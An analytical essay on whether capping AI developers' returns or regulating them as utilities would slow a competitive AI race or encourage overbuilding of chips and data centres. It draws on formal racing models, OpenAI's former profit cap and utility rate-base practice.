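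## Formal models of racing: would capped returns slow AI developers?

In economists' models of the AI race, developers hurry because the winner earns more than the others. A limit on returns would therefore slow them mainly by bringing the winner's profit closer to the losers'. In the most detailed of these models, cutting everyone's profit by the same percentage would leave the race as fast as before. None of the models includes a regulator who sets returns, so these conclusions about limits are inferences. People who want to regulate AI as a utility rarely say what return a developer should earn.

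### Proposals to regulate AI as a utility

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he sees a future in which intelligence is a utility like electricity or water. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) explains what American law has meant by the term, which has covered railroads, banks, grain elevators and slaughterhouses. Most of these businesses sold a service that many others depended on, in markets where competition worked badly. Governments regulated them to keep prices fair, prevent favouritism and spread the service widely. Some of the aims Sitaraman lists involve helping an industry grow faster, and none of them is to slow it down.

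Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They borrow several tools from utility law:

- Structural separation would keep cloud companies out of the model business, much as a 1906 law stopped railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies they had a stake in.
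- Equal-access rules would make chip makers, cloud companies and model developers treat all their customers alike.
- Interoperability rules would make it easier to switch cloud providers, and could require competitors to train a shared model.

They also mention that regulators have sometimes set prices directly, to stop a monopoly from overcharging while allowing it a reasonable return on its capital. They describe this only in general terms and concentrate on access.

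Ali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* recommends similar tools for cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two thirds of the market. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's list of its papers, *governing artificial intelligence*, includes a March 2026 plan for Congress to adopt utility-style regulation after an AI-driven financial crash. Sitaraman directs that research centre and Ali works there, so these proposals come from a small group of people.

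### The case against

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but argue that other companies can train one just as good about six months later for a fraction of the cost. Having many users is also less of an advantage than it was, because developers now improve their models largely by having them practise on problems in virtual environments, which makes data from users less important. Goldstein and Salib point out that earlier warnings of monopoly, including one by the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, came before these changes.

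If Goldstein and Salib are right, a limit on returns might have no effect because profits could already be below it. In a scenario they sketch for 2045, four AI companies compete so fiercely that each keeps only 1% of its $10 trillion annual revenue as profit.

Goldstein and Salib think utility regulation would be a "disaster for AI" even if the industry did become a natural monopoly. Nobody can predict which line of research will succeed, so they want many companies to make large bets, most of which will fail. Under utility regulation, the government would in effect choose among the bets. Goldstein and Salib see slower progress as the main drawback of regulation, whereas people who worry about a race would see it as the main benefit. Their objection is also to a protected monopoly whose price and quality the government controls. They offer fewer arguments against measures that would add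 competitors, which Narechania and Sitaraman mostly propose.

Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that officials would end up deciding which companies deserve support and which technologies get developed. He is arguing against government ownership, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company, so his warning applies less directly to a commission that sets returns. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, mention critics who fear that intervention would mainly protect existing companies and their profits. This fear has some basis in utility regulation, since the law keeps rivals out of utilities' territories.

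### A model of the race

Formal work on AI racing began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2016), which showed how the value of being first can lead developers to neglect safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) uses a more detailed model to estimate how much of developers' hurry comes from the prize for winning.

The model covers a period that begins when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on research that makes its AI systems more capable. It spends a fixed 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. If three developers each spend 50% on capability research, the period lasts 18 months.

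Slower development gives safety researchers more time to learn how to control each new level of capability. It also keeps dangerous models in use for more months, but in Gan's baseline the benefit is larger. If no safety knowledge accumulated, slowing down would only prolong the danger.

A catastrophe caused by any developer leaves all of them with nothing. If there is none, every developer ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π, which represents commercial leadership. Each developer tries to maximise

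chance of no catastrophe × discount for delay × (B + Π × chance of winning)

A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win, but not certain to, because customers may switch to a later model. In the baseline, a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

### What sets the speed

Developers stop speeding up when

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here V is the value of a month, meaning how much the total hazard would fall if every developer delayed by one more month. N is the number of developers, and r is the rate at which they discount later profits, 0.25% a month in the baseline. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, or Π/(Π + NB).

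The condition comes from comparing what a developer gains and loses if it alone takes an extra month. Its models account for 1/N of the hazard, so the delay reduces the total by V/N. The developer loses r because its profit arrives later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its rivals become more likely to win. Setting the gain equal to the sum of the two losses and multiplying by N gives the formula.

With three developers, κ of 7.5% a month and π of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A developer will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least that much. At the baseline's level of danger, that means cutting the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points. If one rule slowed all the developers, none would fall behind a rival, and they would jointly accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

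| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, with π halved to 0.25 | 8% | 29 months | 48.7% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, set to maximise joint profit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

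The 75% and the 18 months are scenario values, not forecasts. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore can't show that real developers are racing for the prize, because he set the prize's strength to match the speed he had assumed.

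The prize also matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Developers then have less reason to hold back, so a weaker prize is enough to explain the same speed. The contest accounts for 44% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it, compared with 65% in the baseline. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, developers would spend at least half their compute on capability research even with no prize for speed.

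### What a limit on returns would change

Gan's model does not include price regulation, but a regulator who limited returns would change B and Π. The formula contains only π, which depends on the ratio of Π to B and not on their size. The table applies the formula to three developers, using invented amounts that match the baseline ratio.

| Rule | Winner's stake | Each loser's stake | π | Chance of catastrophe |
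|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $400 billion | $100 billion | 0.50 | 75% |
| Government takes half of everyone's profit | $200 billion | $50 billion | 0.50 | 75% |
| Every developer pays $50 billion | $350 billion | $50 billion | 0.67 | 81% |
| No developer may keep more than $200 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion | 0.25 | 48.7% |
| No developer may keep more than $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 0 | 12% |

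Taking half of everyone's profit halves both the prize for winning and what a developer would lose in a catastrophe. These effects cancel out, so developers race as fast as before. Sanders's plan for half-ownership would have this result if the government only collected its share, but as an owner it could also vote to slow down. A flat charge makes the race faster, because it takes a larger fraction of a loser's stake than of the winner's.

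A dollar ceiling on profit slows the race because it takes money only from the winner. Rate-of-return regulation instead limits profit to a percentage of the rate base. If a commission allowed every developer the same percentage, a winner with four times a rival's rate base could still earn four times the profit, so developers might compete to expand their rate bases.

How a commission treats the losers matters as much as how it limits the winner. If it held the winner to $200 billion but applied a strict "used and useful" test to the losers, they would earn nothing on data centres their customers had abandoned. If that cut their stakes to $50 billion, the winner would again have four times as much as a loser, and the chance of catastrophe would return to 75%. A commission could slow the race by letting the losers recover their investment, but they would then have less reason to control their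 costs.

The exclusive territory granted under utility regulation could have a larger effect than the limit on returns. With a single developer, N is 1 and the formula reduces to V = r, the same condition as under a common rule. The developer has no rival to beat and takes account of all the hazard it creates. Narechania and Sitaraman want more companies to be able to build models, but in Gan's calculations the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two developers to 81% with four. The increase comes partly from Gan's assumption that each new developer brings its own compute, but Gan cites a 2026 paper in which Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers also shifts those resources towards speed.

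Narechania and Sitaraman's idea of requiring competitors to share their advances would have the opposite effect, because nobody could get far ahead. Gan finds that developers who published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice they would probably publish late and withhold some findings, and each month of secrecy would restore part of the prize for being ahead.

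### The price of compute

In Gan's model, a developer loses only its business in a catastrophe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a disaster that also imposes an extra loss on everyone, including developers. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win the race, and only the winner earns anything.

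In this model, halving the winner's profit has the same effect on developers' choices as leaving the profit alone and doubling both the price of compute and the harm they would suffer in a disaster. The greater harm should make them more careful. A limit on returns could therefore improve safety even if it took the same percentage from everyone, provided developers feared something beyond losing their profits, such as prosecution or their own deaths.

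Dearer compute can make things safer or more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety and performance both grow with the compute a developer spends on them, but that more capable systems are harder to make safe:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here safety is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, A and B are constants, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, performance rises by 41%. Safety falls by 29% if θ is 2 and rises by 19% if θ is 0.5. For identical developers, a higher price of compute improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. Researchers have much better evidence on how performance grows with compute than on how safety does, so nobody can say with confidence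 which case applies.

Rate-of-return regulation may in effect make compute cheaper. In the earlier worked example of the Averch–Johnson effect, a firm whose returns were capped at 12% treated capital as if it cost 4% instead of 10%. If developers treated chips the same way and θ was high, the regulation would make their models less safe.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the regulator wishes. The other developers can no longer compete, so the subsidised one can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely by making the race closer. An exclusive franchise would also remove competitors, without a subsidy, but a regulator that chose the wrong company would have no other to turn to.

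### Developers who watch each other

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one level of research for the whole period, so none can respond if a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. The risk of a disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is past a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research progresses. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

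If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, they don't both race at full speed, and the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of the threshold. In between, either outcome can last. Each firm races if it expects the other to, although both might prefer to slow down together. In this range, firms that trusted each other to pause could slow down without any limit on their returns.

Multiplying both firms' profits by the same number changes nothing in this model either. What matters is how fast profits grow with capability. Starting at the safety threshold, the firms do better by keeping pace with it together than by racing together if

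hazard ≥ (1 − g) × growth of profits when both race

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and the hazard is an average over the race. For example, if g is 0.5 and racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, they do better to keep pace when the hazard is at least 5% a year. If regulation cut that growth to 6%, a hazard of 3% would be enough. A limit on returns could therefore make restraint more attractive, though each firm would still need to believe that the other would hold back.

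That belief is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can keep new capabilities secret, the more it gains by breaking an agreement, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A rate case would make developers disclose their spending on compute, which might help, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal how capable an unreleased model was.

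### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, a leading developer, has already limited its investors' returns. It had been a non-profit until March 2019, when it set up a "capped-profit" company to raise money. The company's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

A limit that high would affect decisions only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. Below the limit, investors gained from each extra dollar of profit as they would at any other company. Above it, the money would have gone to the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, so the organisation still had a reason to win. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 while the cap was in force, which is consistent with the cap having little effect on speed, though nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without it.

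The cap also applied to only one company. Even if it had slowed OpenAI down, its rivals would have kept most of their reasons to race. In Gan's model, if one of three developers slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two reduce their research only from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, but it would fall to 6% if all three slowed down.

OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and its investors now hold ordinary shares. In May, Altman had told employees that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many strong ones. His reason fits the theory that a company can afford to limit its own returns when it has no close rivals. But a company that wanted to raise more money would be expected to give the same reason.

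### Motives other than profit

Founders may want to be first for fame, for influence over how the world uses AI, or because they believe their rivals would be less careful. A limit on returns doesn't weaken any of these motives. Suppose the winner in the earlier table gains $300 billion more than a loser, but half of that is the value its founders place on being first. A regulator who removed the whole financial advantage would leave the other $150 billion. Interpolating from Gan's results then gives a chance of catastrophe of nearly 60%, rather than 12%.

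Capping profit could also make such founders spend more on research. As Alchian and Kessel argued about regulated monopolies, managers spend freely on what they like when they can't keep the money. If a developer had to hand over any profit above its limit, spending a billion dollars of that excess on research would cost its shareholders nothing. A commission could disallow the spending, but only if it decided that the research was imprudent.

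Lower returns might still slow these developers by making it harder to raise money. Gan's model leaves this out, because its developers' compute doubles every six months whatever they expect to earn. Real developers depend on investors to pay for chips and data centres, and investors may care more about profit than founders do. But a developer short of money might also cut its safety research. The model treats safety research as fixed, so it can't show whether this would happen. If that research produced a quarter less knowledge each month in the model, the three developers would race at their maximum speed and the chance of catastrophe would be 89%.

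### Limiting speed instead of profit

On 29 September 2026 the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the head of the chip company Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

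Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before by speeding up. The accord could still reduce risk if the audits led companies to do more safety work. In the model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every developer's compute cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The developers offset some of the safety gain by going faster, raising capability research from 50% of compute to 75%. If a common rule also set their speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

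Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race as long as its rivals are racing.

A government could limit speed directly by restricting how much compute each developer uses for capability research. In Gan's model, the best such rule that delays the end of the period by no more than a year cuts the chance of catastrophe to 47%. A ceiling on returns that halves the winner's stake has almost the same effect, but a regulator would need to know how much the winner stood to gain, and how far that depended on arriving early, to choose the right ceiling. Limiting speed would require information about how developers are currently using their chips,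 which is hard to verify but does not have to be forecast.

A limit on returns would also make a speed rule easier to enforce, but inspections would still be needed. Under a speed rule, a developer that cheats gets ahead of rivals that obey. In the baseline, at the common rule's pace, each month saved by cheating gains the developer 8.3%, in the formula's units, and loses it 0.25%. Halving π reduces the gain to 4.5%, which still leaves cheating very profitable.

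### Foreign rivals

The three developers in Gan's model are all in one country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that regulation is much harder to apply across borders, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already warn that it would make the United States lose ground to its competitors.

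A national commission could limit what a foreign developer earned from customers in the commission's country, but not what it earned elsewhere. The foreign developer would keep more of the profit from winning, so it would have more reason to race than domestic developers would. If a foreign government was funding the research to gain a military advantage, a limit on profit would hardly affect that research. A limit on the speed of development could cover both countries if their governments agreed to it and each could check how the other was using its chips.

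## Compute in a rate base: would regulated AI developers overbuild?

If a commission let an AI developer earn more than its cost of capital, the developer would have a reason to buy more chips and data centres than its customers needed, as long as those customers had no cheaper rival. It could use the surplus chips to train more capable models, which might do more harm than leaving the chips idle. No commission has yet set an AI developer's returns, so these are inferences from theory and from the behaviour of utilities. Unregulated technology companies are already building very fast, so regulation might not lead to more building than happens now.

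Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expected the most capable AI models to tend towards natural monopoly, and thought governments might eventually have to regulate their developers like utilities. But they saw problems with limits on prices or revenue. Developers will invest too much if the regulator allows too high a return, and they will invest too little or let quality fall if political pressure pushes a price cap too low. The regulator may also struggle to learn a developer's costs, which change quickly as the technology advances.

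### A rate base of chips

Suppose a developer buys $100 billion of chips and the commission adds them to its rate base. The allowed return, s, is 12%, the cost of capital, r, is 10%, and the developer depreciates the chips evenly over five years.

| Year | Rate base at start | Depreciation | Return at 12% | Part of return above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $20 billion | $12.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
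| 2 | $80 billion | $20 billion | $9.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 3 | $60 billion | $20 billion | $7.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 4 | $40 billion | $20 billion | $4.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 5 | $20 billion | $20 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Total | | $100 billion | $36.0 billion | $6.0 billion |

Customers pay $136 billion for chips that investors would have supplied for $130 billion. The extra $6 billion is the developer's reward for buying them. Because it arrives over five years, it is worth about $4.8 billion at the start.

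At this rate, $1 billion of chips earns the developer $60 million more than its investors require. If it instead spends the $1 billion on safety researchers' salaries and passes the cost through to customers, it makes no profit on that spending.

The developer collects its $6 billion only if customers will pay the regulated price. If rivals keep prices below that level, adding chips increases the rate base but not revenue. The developer can therefore earn a return by overbuilding only if it has the natural monopoly that Vipra and Korinek expected, which Goldstein and Salib dispute, or if a government keeps rivals out.

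The effect might also be modest. American utilities had 2% to 4% more capital for each extra percentage point of return on equity. If AI developers responded the same way, a developer with $100 billion of chips would add $2 billion to $4 billion more for an extra point.

### Short-lived chips and long-lived buildings

A dollar spent on chips earns a return for only a few years. With the same gap between s and r, $100 billion of power lines that last 40 years would bring a utility $41 billion above its cost of capital, compared with $6 billion for the developer. But the developer has to replace its chips every five years, so it can adjust its spending sooner if the rules change.

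Short asset lives don't prevent overbuilding in the strict Averch–Johnson model, where a monopoly keeps adding capital until its return falls to the regulatory limit. In the earlier worked example, the firm with a 12% limit used 2.5 times as much capital per worker as the cheapest method required. Adding depreciation of 20% a year raises that to 2.8 times.

Developers also build things that last much longer than chips. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Alphabet, Google's parent company, put about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of about six years. The other 35% went into data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Suppose a regulated developer split $100 billion the same way and its data centres lasted 25 years.

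| | Amount | Life | Return above cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $65 billion | 6 years | $4.6 billion |
| Data centres | $35 billion | 25 years | $9.1 billion |

The buildings cost about half as much as the servers but bring in twice the surplus. A regulated developer would therefore gain more from building data centres early than from buying extra chips to put in them.

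Companies have some freedom to choose the useful lives they assume for their equipment. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, writes that large technology companies once commonly depreciated servers over three or four years and now use five or six. In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI was advancing so fast. In the same reporting season, Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Cooper doesn't think this shows either company is wrong, since they may plan to replace their equipment at different times.

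In a rate case, the choice of depreciation period would affect what customers pay. Depreciating $100 billion of chips over six years instead of five would raise the surplus from $6 billion to $7 billion. It would also leave the developer with more to lose if the chips became obsolete early, because after four years it would still have $33 billion to recover instead of $20 billion. Amazon recorded about $920 million of charges when it decided to retire some equipment early. A regulated developer would ask its customers to pay such a charge.

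### Rented compute and capitalised research

Many developers rent compute instead of owning it. A commission would normally treat the rent as an operating cost, so the developer would earn no return on it. That would give the developer a reason to buy chips even where renting was cheaper.

Renting may be more profitable, though, if the developer and its compute supplier have the same owner. Suppose a cloud company that the commission doesn't regulate charges its own AI developer $12 billion a year for compute worth $10 billion. The developer passes the $12 billion on to customers, and the owner keeps the extra $2 billion. American electricity regulators already face this problem when a utility buys power from a plant that its parent company owns. Federal regulators give such contracts special scrutiny for this reason, according to *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025),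 a report from the Harvard Electricity Law Initiative.

Some arrangements combine owning and renting. Fitzgerald reports that Meta is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. If Meta were a regulated developer, its commission would have to decide whether the rate base should include only Meta's $8.2 billion share or also the value of the leases.

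The commission could also treat research as capital, as West Virginia's regulator did with the wages of Hope Natural Gas's drilling crews. If a developer could add $1 billion of safety salaries to its rate base and recover them over five years, it would earn the same $60 million as on chips. But it would also ask to add the salaries of the people who make its models more capable. The commission might accept that request more readily, because capability research produces a model that customers use, while a study of how a model might deceive people produces nothing to sell. If only capability research counted as capital, the bias against safety staff would get worse.

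### How AI differs from electricity

A commission can judge whether a utility has overbuilt by comparing its plants' capacity with its customers' demand. An AI developer's demand is much harder to forecast, partly because the amount of compute needed for each task keeps changing. In October 2026 Meta told investors that it expected to make its AI system Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If a developer achieved this with all its services, it could serve the same demand with a tenth of its chips, but if lower prices led people to use 20 times as much, it would need twice as many chips as it started with. A commission that approved $100 billion of chips in advance could therefore allow far too many or far too few.

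Falling computing costs also make the rate base overstate what equipment is worth. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that when computing gets cheaper, a chip's book value exceeds the cost of replacing its capacity, and rivals with newer chips can charge less. Suppose the price of a given amount of computing halves every year. Two years after the developer spent $100 billion, a rival could buy the same capacity for $25 billion. That year, the regulated developer would charge its customers $27.2 billion for its chips, including the 12% return. The rival would need only $7.5 billion to cover its depreciation and a 10% return. Customers would leave if they could, and the rest would pay more than three times what the computing was worth.

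The biggest difference is what happens to the surplus. A utility that builds one power station too many has to leave some of its capacity idle. A developer can use the same chips to serve customers, train a more capable model or test whether a model is safe, and can switch between these uses quickly. If regulation led it to buy more chips than its customers needed, it would probably use much of the surplus for research. If it divided $4 billion of surplus chips between capability and safety research in the 50-to-5 ratio from Gan's racing model, capability would get about $3.6 billion and safety about $0.4 billion.

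Customers would then pay for faster development as well as wasted equipment. In Jensen and colleagues' model, cheaper compute could make AI either safer or more dangerous. An overbuilt electricity grid carries no comparable risk, so a surplus of compute could do more harm than we would expect from utilities' experience.

### What companies build without regulation

The four largest American builders of data centres expect to spend over $700 billion on capital in 2026. Fitzgerald collected their October forecasts.

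| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

Some of this money isn't for AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Still, the four companies together spent 84% more in that quarter than a year earlier, and no regulator guaranteed their returns.

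It isn't clear that AI developers are building too much. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). But a shortage today is weak evidence that customers will want the capacity companies are ordering for later years. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments.

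For now, investors bear the risk of overbuilding. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of the cash its operations brought in, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its shares fell by almost 13% after it announced the results, though investors were also worried about slow growth in its search business. Alphabet didn't cut its plans, and it still expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Shareholders may already do little to restrain building, and they would do even less with a guaranteed return, because customers would bear the losses.

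A limit on returns could also reduce building by removing the large profits that companies hope to win. Suppose a developer buys $100 billion of extra chips, and customers' payments for using them would just cover their cost and the 10% return its investors require. If the chips also raise the developer's chance of winning a separate $200 billion prize by 10 percentage points, they are worth $20 billion more to it than they cost. If the commission removed the prize and allowed a 12% return, that gain would fall to $6 billion. Regulation might therefore lead a developer in a close race to buy fewer chips, but it would give a developer with no rivals a reason to buy more.

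#### Borrowing for AI

Much of the money for new data centres now comes from lenders. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in the *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026). It thinks trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others. The bank estimates that large technology companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's amount, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

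The bank is warning about how companies pay for data centres, and doesn't claim that they have built too many. Regulation would change who bears the financing risk. If a commission let developers recover the cost of their chips from customers, lenders would feel safer, so developers could borrow more cheaply and might borrow even more. A commission could at least require them to disclose their leases and guarantees, which the bank says are hard to assess from outside.

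### Utilities that build for data centres

Electric utilities are already adding to their rate bases because of AI. They earn a return on the lines and substations that serve data centres, so they gain from forecasting high demand. Martin and Peskoe argue that utilities publish optimistic forecasts partly to show investors how much capital they will be able to spend. Several utilities may also include the same project in their forecasts, because a company looking for power often approaches more than one.

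American Electric Power (AEP), whose customers across several states use 35 gigawatts at peak, expected at least 15 gigawatts of new demand from data centres by 2030. Its Ohio utility said customers had expressed interest in another 30 gigawatts. Oncor, in Texas, announced 82 gigawatts of potential demand, about as much as the whole Texas market used at its 2024 peak. Most of these projects may be real, but the utilities often keep the details confidential, so outsiders can't check.

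Flood (2026) argues in *Governing the Grid* that there is the opposite problem, with private power companies having too little incentive to build ahead of demand. Both views could be right about different parts of the system. In many states a commission allows a return on power lines, while the owners of power plants earn only what the market pays. The evidence from data centres is therefore most relevant to a developer whose whole rate base earned an allowed return.

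#### Who pays for the new lines

Commissions usually spread the cost of a bigger grid across all customers, on the view that everybody benefits. In December 2023 the organisation that runs the grid from New Jersey to Chicago approved $5 billion of new transmission lines, partly because of data centres in Virginia. It assigned about 10% of the cost to Maryland's utilities, which on average recover 66% of their transmission costs from households, so Maryland households would pay about $330 million. They may get a more reliable grid, but they didn't create most of the need for the new lines.

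The cost can be higher if the data centres never open. The lines are then stranded, meaning the customers they were built for will not pay for them, and other customers may have to.

Martin and Peskoe examined nearly 50 proceedings about prices for data centres and doubted utilities' assurances that other customers were not paying the data centres' costs. In many cases the contract was secret and the commission approved it with little analysis. This is good evidence that commissions weren't checking, but it doesn't show how much other customers lost. A commission that regulated AI developers would face the same difficulty if developers signed confidential contracts with their largest customers.

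#### Special tariffs for very large customers

States have responded with tariffs that make data centres commit money before the utility builds. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found a sharp rise in such tariffs since early 2025, as reported in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026). Under the version AEP first proposed in Ohio, a data centre would pay at least 90% of the costs associated with its maximum demand for ten years. A company that reserved 500 megawatts and used only 200 would still pay for 450.

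Idaho put the principle into law. Since July 2026, a new customer there that needs more than 50 megawatts has had to sign a commission-approved contract, pay for everything the utility would not have built without it, and provide financial security in case it leaves (Glosser, 2026, *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*). Florida passed a law the same year on the ground that very large customers impose "a disproportionate risk on the other ratepayers" (Guffey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, in a staff memo to the state's commission).

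Other decisions have been less strict. Texas's commission dropped a non-refundable connection fee it had proposed in March and gave projects more time to meet deadlines, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. In October federal regulators approved Duke Energy's rules for large customers in the Carolinas. One regulator, David Rosner, called the new protections meaningful but imperfect and said consumer protections were "inadequate across the country", according to Howland (2026), in *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*.

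These tariffs protect other customers without weakening the utility's incentive to build. The utility still earns its return on a new substation, and the data centre's guarantee makes that return safer. The tariffs restrain building because a company that must pay for the capacity it reserves will reserve less. Pennsylvania's commission may go further, since it plans to consider returns on equity along with data-centre growth (DiGangi, 2026, *Pennsylvania PUC to consider ratemaking, ROE and curtailment*).

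A commission could ask an AI developer's large customers for similar commitments. A bank that wanted guaranteed access to a model for five years could agree to pay for the chips whether or not it used them. But no customer orders the compute that the developer uses for its own research, so no customer could guarantee payment for it.

### Setting the return close to the cost of capital

Shrinking the gap between s and r is the most direct way to remove the reward for overbuilding. If the commission in the example allowed 10.5% instead of 12%, the surplus on $100 billion of chips would fall from $6 billion to $1.5 billion.

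But the commission has to estimate r, and there are few AI developers to compare. If investors actually required 13%, the developer would lose $7.5 billion over the chips' life and would stop buying them if it could. It might also cut safety staff to save money, which would be the kind of decline in quality that Vipra and Korinek feared. A return that was generous when the commission set it could also soon be too low, because demand for capital to build data centres may itself be pushing up real interest rates, according to the Bank of England.

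A commission could reduce this risk by adjusting the return automatically when bond yields change. It would still have to guess how much extra return investors wanted for the risks of AI, which is the larger part of the uncertainty.

### Approving new capacity in advance

Many states make a utility obtain a certificate of need before it builds a power plant. A regulator could likewise make an AI developer show why it needs a new data centre. Unlike lowering the allowed return, this requirement would let the regulator consider danger as well as cost, and refuse capacity that would mainly speed up the development of more powerful models.

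The process would have to be much faster than a typical rate case. The Iowa case took about a year, which is a fifth of a chip's life in the example. The commission could instead approve a total amount of compute each year and let the developer choose the equipment. It could also release that amount in stages, as some states do for data-centre power, and release each stage only if customers had used the last one.

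Approval would depend on forecasts that the developer supplies, and utilities' inflated forecasts suggest that developers could inflate theirs too. Approval would also protect the developer if demand fell short, because it could cite the commission's agreement with its forecast as evidence that it had acted prudently.

### Disallowing unused chips

Under a strict "used and useful" test, the commission would remove idle chips from the rate base. If a fifth of the $100 billion of chips stood idle in the first year, the developer would lose $4 billion of depreciation and $2.4 billion of return.

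The developer could avoid this loss by using the idle chips, for example for another training run. The test would then turn wasted spending into extra capability research that customers pay for. The test works better for power stations because a utility can't run a surplus plant unless somebody uses the electricity.

The commission could count in the rate base only the chips that served paying customers or did research it had approved. This resembles the state rules that tie a utility's cost recovery to actual demand. In Gan's baseline, where half the compute goes to capability research, shareholders would bear the cost of $50 billion of the $100 billion of chips, unless the commission approved some of that research. They would want a higher return on the rest, and the developer would have a strong reason to describe its capability research as safety research.

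### Treating chips and salaries alike

Regulators could instead follow Britain's RIIO rules, which add a fixed share of all spending to the rate base, whatever the company buys. If the share were 60%, $1 billion spent on chips, rented compute or researchers would add $600 million to the rate base and earn the company $36 million above the cost of capital over five years.

The developer would no longer have a reason to prefer buying chips to hiring people, or to own hardware rather than rent it. It would still gain from spending more, so the commission would need to cap its total spending, as under RIIO. But if the developer kept part of any saving, it could profit by laying off safety researchers, and customers might not notice for years.

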